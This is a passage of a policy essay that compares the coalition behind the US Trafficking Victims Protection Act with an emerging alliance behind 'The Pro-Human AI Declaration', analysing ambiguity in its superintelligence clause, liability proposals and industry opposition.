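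This last interview is the best evidence for why abolitionist feminists chose trafficking. Much of Bernstein's other evidence is weaker evidence about the TVPA, because most of the events she gives dates for took place between 2006 and 2011. The young evangelicals she met were trying to distinguish themselves from the older Christian right, but the leaders who endorsed Smith's bill in 1999 included Colson, James Dobson and Richard Land, who were part of that older right.

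A shared wish to imprison traffickers also cannot explain why these two groups in particular came together, because the Clinton administration, the service organisations and nearly every member of Congress wanted the same thing. The two groups differed from the rest in wanting to punish people who profit from prostitution without using force. Abolitionists did not want to punish women in prostitution, although Bernstein argues that police often arrested or deported them in the name of protecting them.

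Bernstein's theory fits the events of 2007 much better. The coalition asked Congress to make ordinary pimping a federal crime, and Leidholdt told a United Nations meeting that year that only "fear of arrest" stops traffickers from reoffending. Bernstein thinks a punitive approach made trafficking an attractive issue for the state, but the Justice Department, whose prosecutors would have gained the new powers, fought the proposal for a year.

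Her criticism of what the allies neglected is stronger. She argues that anti-trafficking campaigns were much better at criminalising poor people than at giving victims concrete help, and she wanted more attention to debt, trade and the conditions that push people into dangerous migration. The TVPA included visas and benefits, so criminal punishment was never its only purpose. But officials granted relatively few of the visas, and the law did almost nothing to address the causes of migration.

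For AI, Bernstein's approach suggests looking for a remedy that the allies support for different reasons. The most likely one is punishing AI companies. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* would make developers liable for defects and inadequate safety controls, and allow lawsuits over harms that take years to appear. It would also create criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. A bereaved parent, a safety researcher and a conservative who resents Silicon Valley could all support these measures.

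By the same reasoning, economic remedies are the most likely to drop out. The Declaration calls for sharing the benefits of AI "broadly" but does not explain how, and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute had to put collective bargaining in its own statement. An important moral difference is that Bernstein objects to punishment partly because it falls on poor migrants and young Black and Latino men, whereas liability for AI companies would fall mainly on some of the richest people in the world.

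### A law that each side could read its own way

Another Pen for Western Culture reports that one observer of the October 2000 event remarked that Bennett, Steinem, Colson and Gloria Feldt of Planned Parenthood were "all saying the same thing". They were all supporting the same bill, but each could believe that it did something different. Political scientists sometimes call this productive ambiguity. A text passes because its supporters do not have to agree on what it means, and the people who carry it out decide its meaning later.

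The TVPA's wording was fairly clear, however. The Public Eye reports that abolitionists pressed Wellstone to define sex trafficking without requiring force, fraud or coercion, and that he refused. The final act contains both a definition like the one they wanted and a narrower one that includes the requirement. The ambiguity was about the law's purpose. Abolitionists could see it as a first step towards ending prostitution, while service providers could see it as a law against forced labour of every kind.

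After 2001 the abolitionist view did well because people who held it worked in government or influenced people who did. Lederer, who had helped broker the alliance in 1999, became a State Department adviser. Hughes credits her with convincing the Bush administration that trafficking was a national security issue. In 2005 Lederer recalled that other organisations had treated sex trafficking as a kind of labour trafficking, and said that she and her allies had wanted a new policy. Hughes later wrote that Bush's directive was consistent with both radical feminist theory and conservative religious philosophy. The directive could therefore be read in almost as many ways as the law, though it left out feminists who supported sex workers' rights.

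Officials could decide only what Congress had left open. The Bush administration had wide discretion over grants and diplomacy, and used it to oppose prostitution. It had much less discretion over criminal charges, because prosecutors had to prove coercion in cases involving adults. Congress itself enacted the anti-prostitution pledge that abolitionists wanted in 2003, but declined in 2008 to create the federal crime of pimping they sought. Productive ambiguity therefore explains what happened to the TVPA's programmes much better than what happened to its criminal provisions. It may also explain why some coalition members later felt deceived.

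### The superintelligence clause

The AI allies have relied on ambiguity more openly. In the version of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* published by the Future of Life Institute, signatories agree with "the spirit" of its principles. The Project Liberty Institute endorsed the Declaration but added that some provisions on liability and competition would need elaboration before they could become policy.

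The clause on superintelligence is a good example. It would prohibit development until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". The following readings are inferences from the wording and from what different signatories want:

| Words | A permissive reading | A restrictive reading | Who would probably decide |
|---|---|---|---|
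| "Superintelligence" | AI that surpasses people at almost everything | Any model that might soon lead to such a system | Congress, or an agency if Congress left the term undefined |
| "Development" | Training a system meant to be superintelligent | Research that could contribute to one, including AI that improves AI | The agency enforcing the ban, then the courts |
| "Prohibited" | A rule for companies in the United States | An international ban that also covers China | Congress for the first; the president and Senate for a treaty |
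| "Broad scientific consensus" | A clear majority of experts, including company scientists | Near-unanimity among scientists with no financial interest | Whoever appointed the expert panel |
| "Safely and controllably" | Operators can reliably shut the system down | The system also poses no serious threat to jobs, families or self-government | The agency setting safety standards |
| "Strong public buy-in" | A majority in opinion polls | A vote in Congress or a referendum | Congress |

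The signatories can endorse the clause without settling any of this. A safety researcher can treat it as a pause until scientists learn to control advanced AI. A pastor who thinks nobody should build a rival to human beings can treat it as permanent, because he may expect its conditions never to be met. A union can hope that "public buy-in" will give workers some bargaining power.

They would have to settle it if Congress wrote the clause into law. Suppose Congress asked 20 scientists whether a company could safely build superintelligence, and 15 thought it could, while five thought it might kill everyone. The company could claim that three-quarters of the panel was a broad consensus. PauseAI would presumably answer that no engineer would open a bridge if a quarter of the inspectors expected it to collapse. The result would depend on who had chosen the panel and whether Congress had set a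 threshold for consensus.

Public support would be just as easy to dispute. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) asked likely voters to choose between pairs of opposing statements, and a company could commission a poll with different statements. Even with fair wording, opinion might change during a project.

If Congress copied the Declaration's language into law, a federal agency led by a presidential appointee would have to interpret it first, and companies would then sue. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear law, although Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion. FLI, which organised the Declaration, would have no official say at any stage.

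More detailed wording would help only up to a point. The TVPA listed seven factors for judging whether a foreign government was making "serious and sustained efforts" against trafficking, and State Department officials still traded one country's grade for another's. An administration that wanted to approve an AI project could probably find a consensus in the same way.

The trafficking law also suggests a way to limit officials' discretion. Congress attached the law's criminal penalties to the narrower definition of trafficking, which most people accepted, and used the broader one mainly for grants. An AI law could ban a few specific things, such as systems that can copy themselves or resist shutdown, both of which the Declaration opposes. It could use a broader definition of superintelligence only to decide which projects the government must monitor. Every signatory would get less than the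 Declaration seems to promise, but they would know what the law would do.

### Differences that limit the comparison

Traffickers had no lobby to donate to members of Congress or argue that regulation would cost jobs. AI companies can do both. They also have expertise that legislators need, and they can argue that strict rules would help China.

Two related campaigns give some idea of how a left–right alliance fares against business opposition. In 2001 the House passed a Sudan bill that would have barred foreign oil companies operating in Sudan from raising money on American markets. The Bush administration and people in the financial industry opposed this restriction, and the final law left it out. In 2017 large internet companies opposed the bill that became FOSTA-SESTA until its Senate sponsors changed the wording. Both times Congress passed a law, but only after removing or softening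 provisions businesses disliked. If AI follows the same pattern, an alliance would probably find it easier to pass a law than to keep the provisions that would cost companies most.

However, the AI industry is more divided than the oil companies were. Anthropic has given money to a group that favours stricter rules. These divisions make the industry easier to defeat on some questions, but they also mean part of the alliance depends on money from a company it wants to regulate.

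The AI allies also disagree more about which harm matters. Evangelicals and feminists argued over women who chose to sell sex, but both thought a woman traffickers had deceived and imprisoned in a brothel was a victim, so they could base a law on her case. The AI allies have no comparable case. A parent may care most about a chatbot that encouraged a child's suicide, a union about layoffs, and a safety advocate about human extinction, which has not happened and which many of the allies' supporters doubt will.

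That makes it easier for opponents to divide them. Companies could offer parents a strong law on children's online safety in return for weak rules on frontier models. Megan Garcia has said that parents would refuse, but she cannot speak for all of them, and a parent who accepted would get what she had campaigned for. In 1999 an offer to protect only the victims evangelicals cared about most, or only those feminists did, would have made little sense because they were mostly the same women. Partners who wanted to protect farm workers and domestic servants could more easily have lost out.

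Finally, the TVPA is one case, and people study it largely because it succeeded. Nobody seems to have counted how often alliances between political opponents fail. Whittier suspects they are less effective than ordinary coalitions, but her study covers a single campaign. Suppose ten such alliances formed in the 1990s and nine collapsed before they had a bill. A historian of the survivor would find brokers, a truce on abortion and a text that each side could interpret in its own way. She would have to check how many of the other nine had these features too before she could tell whether any of them made the difference.
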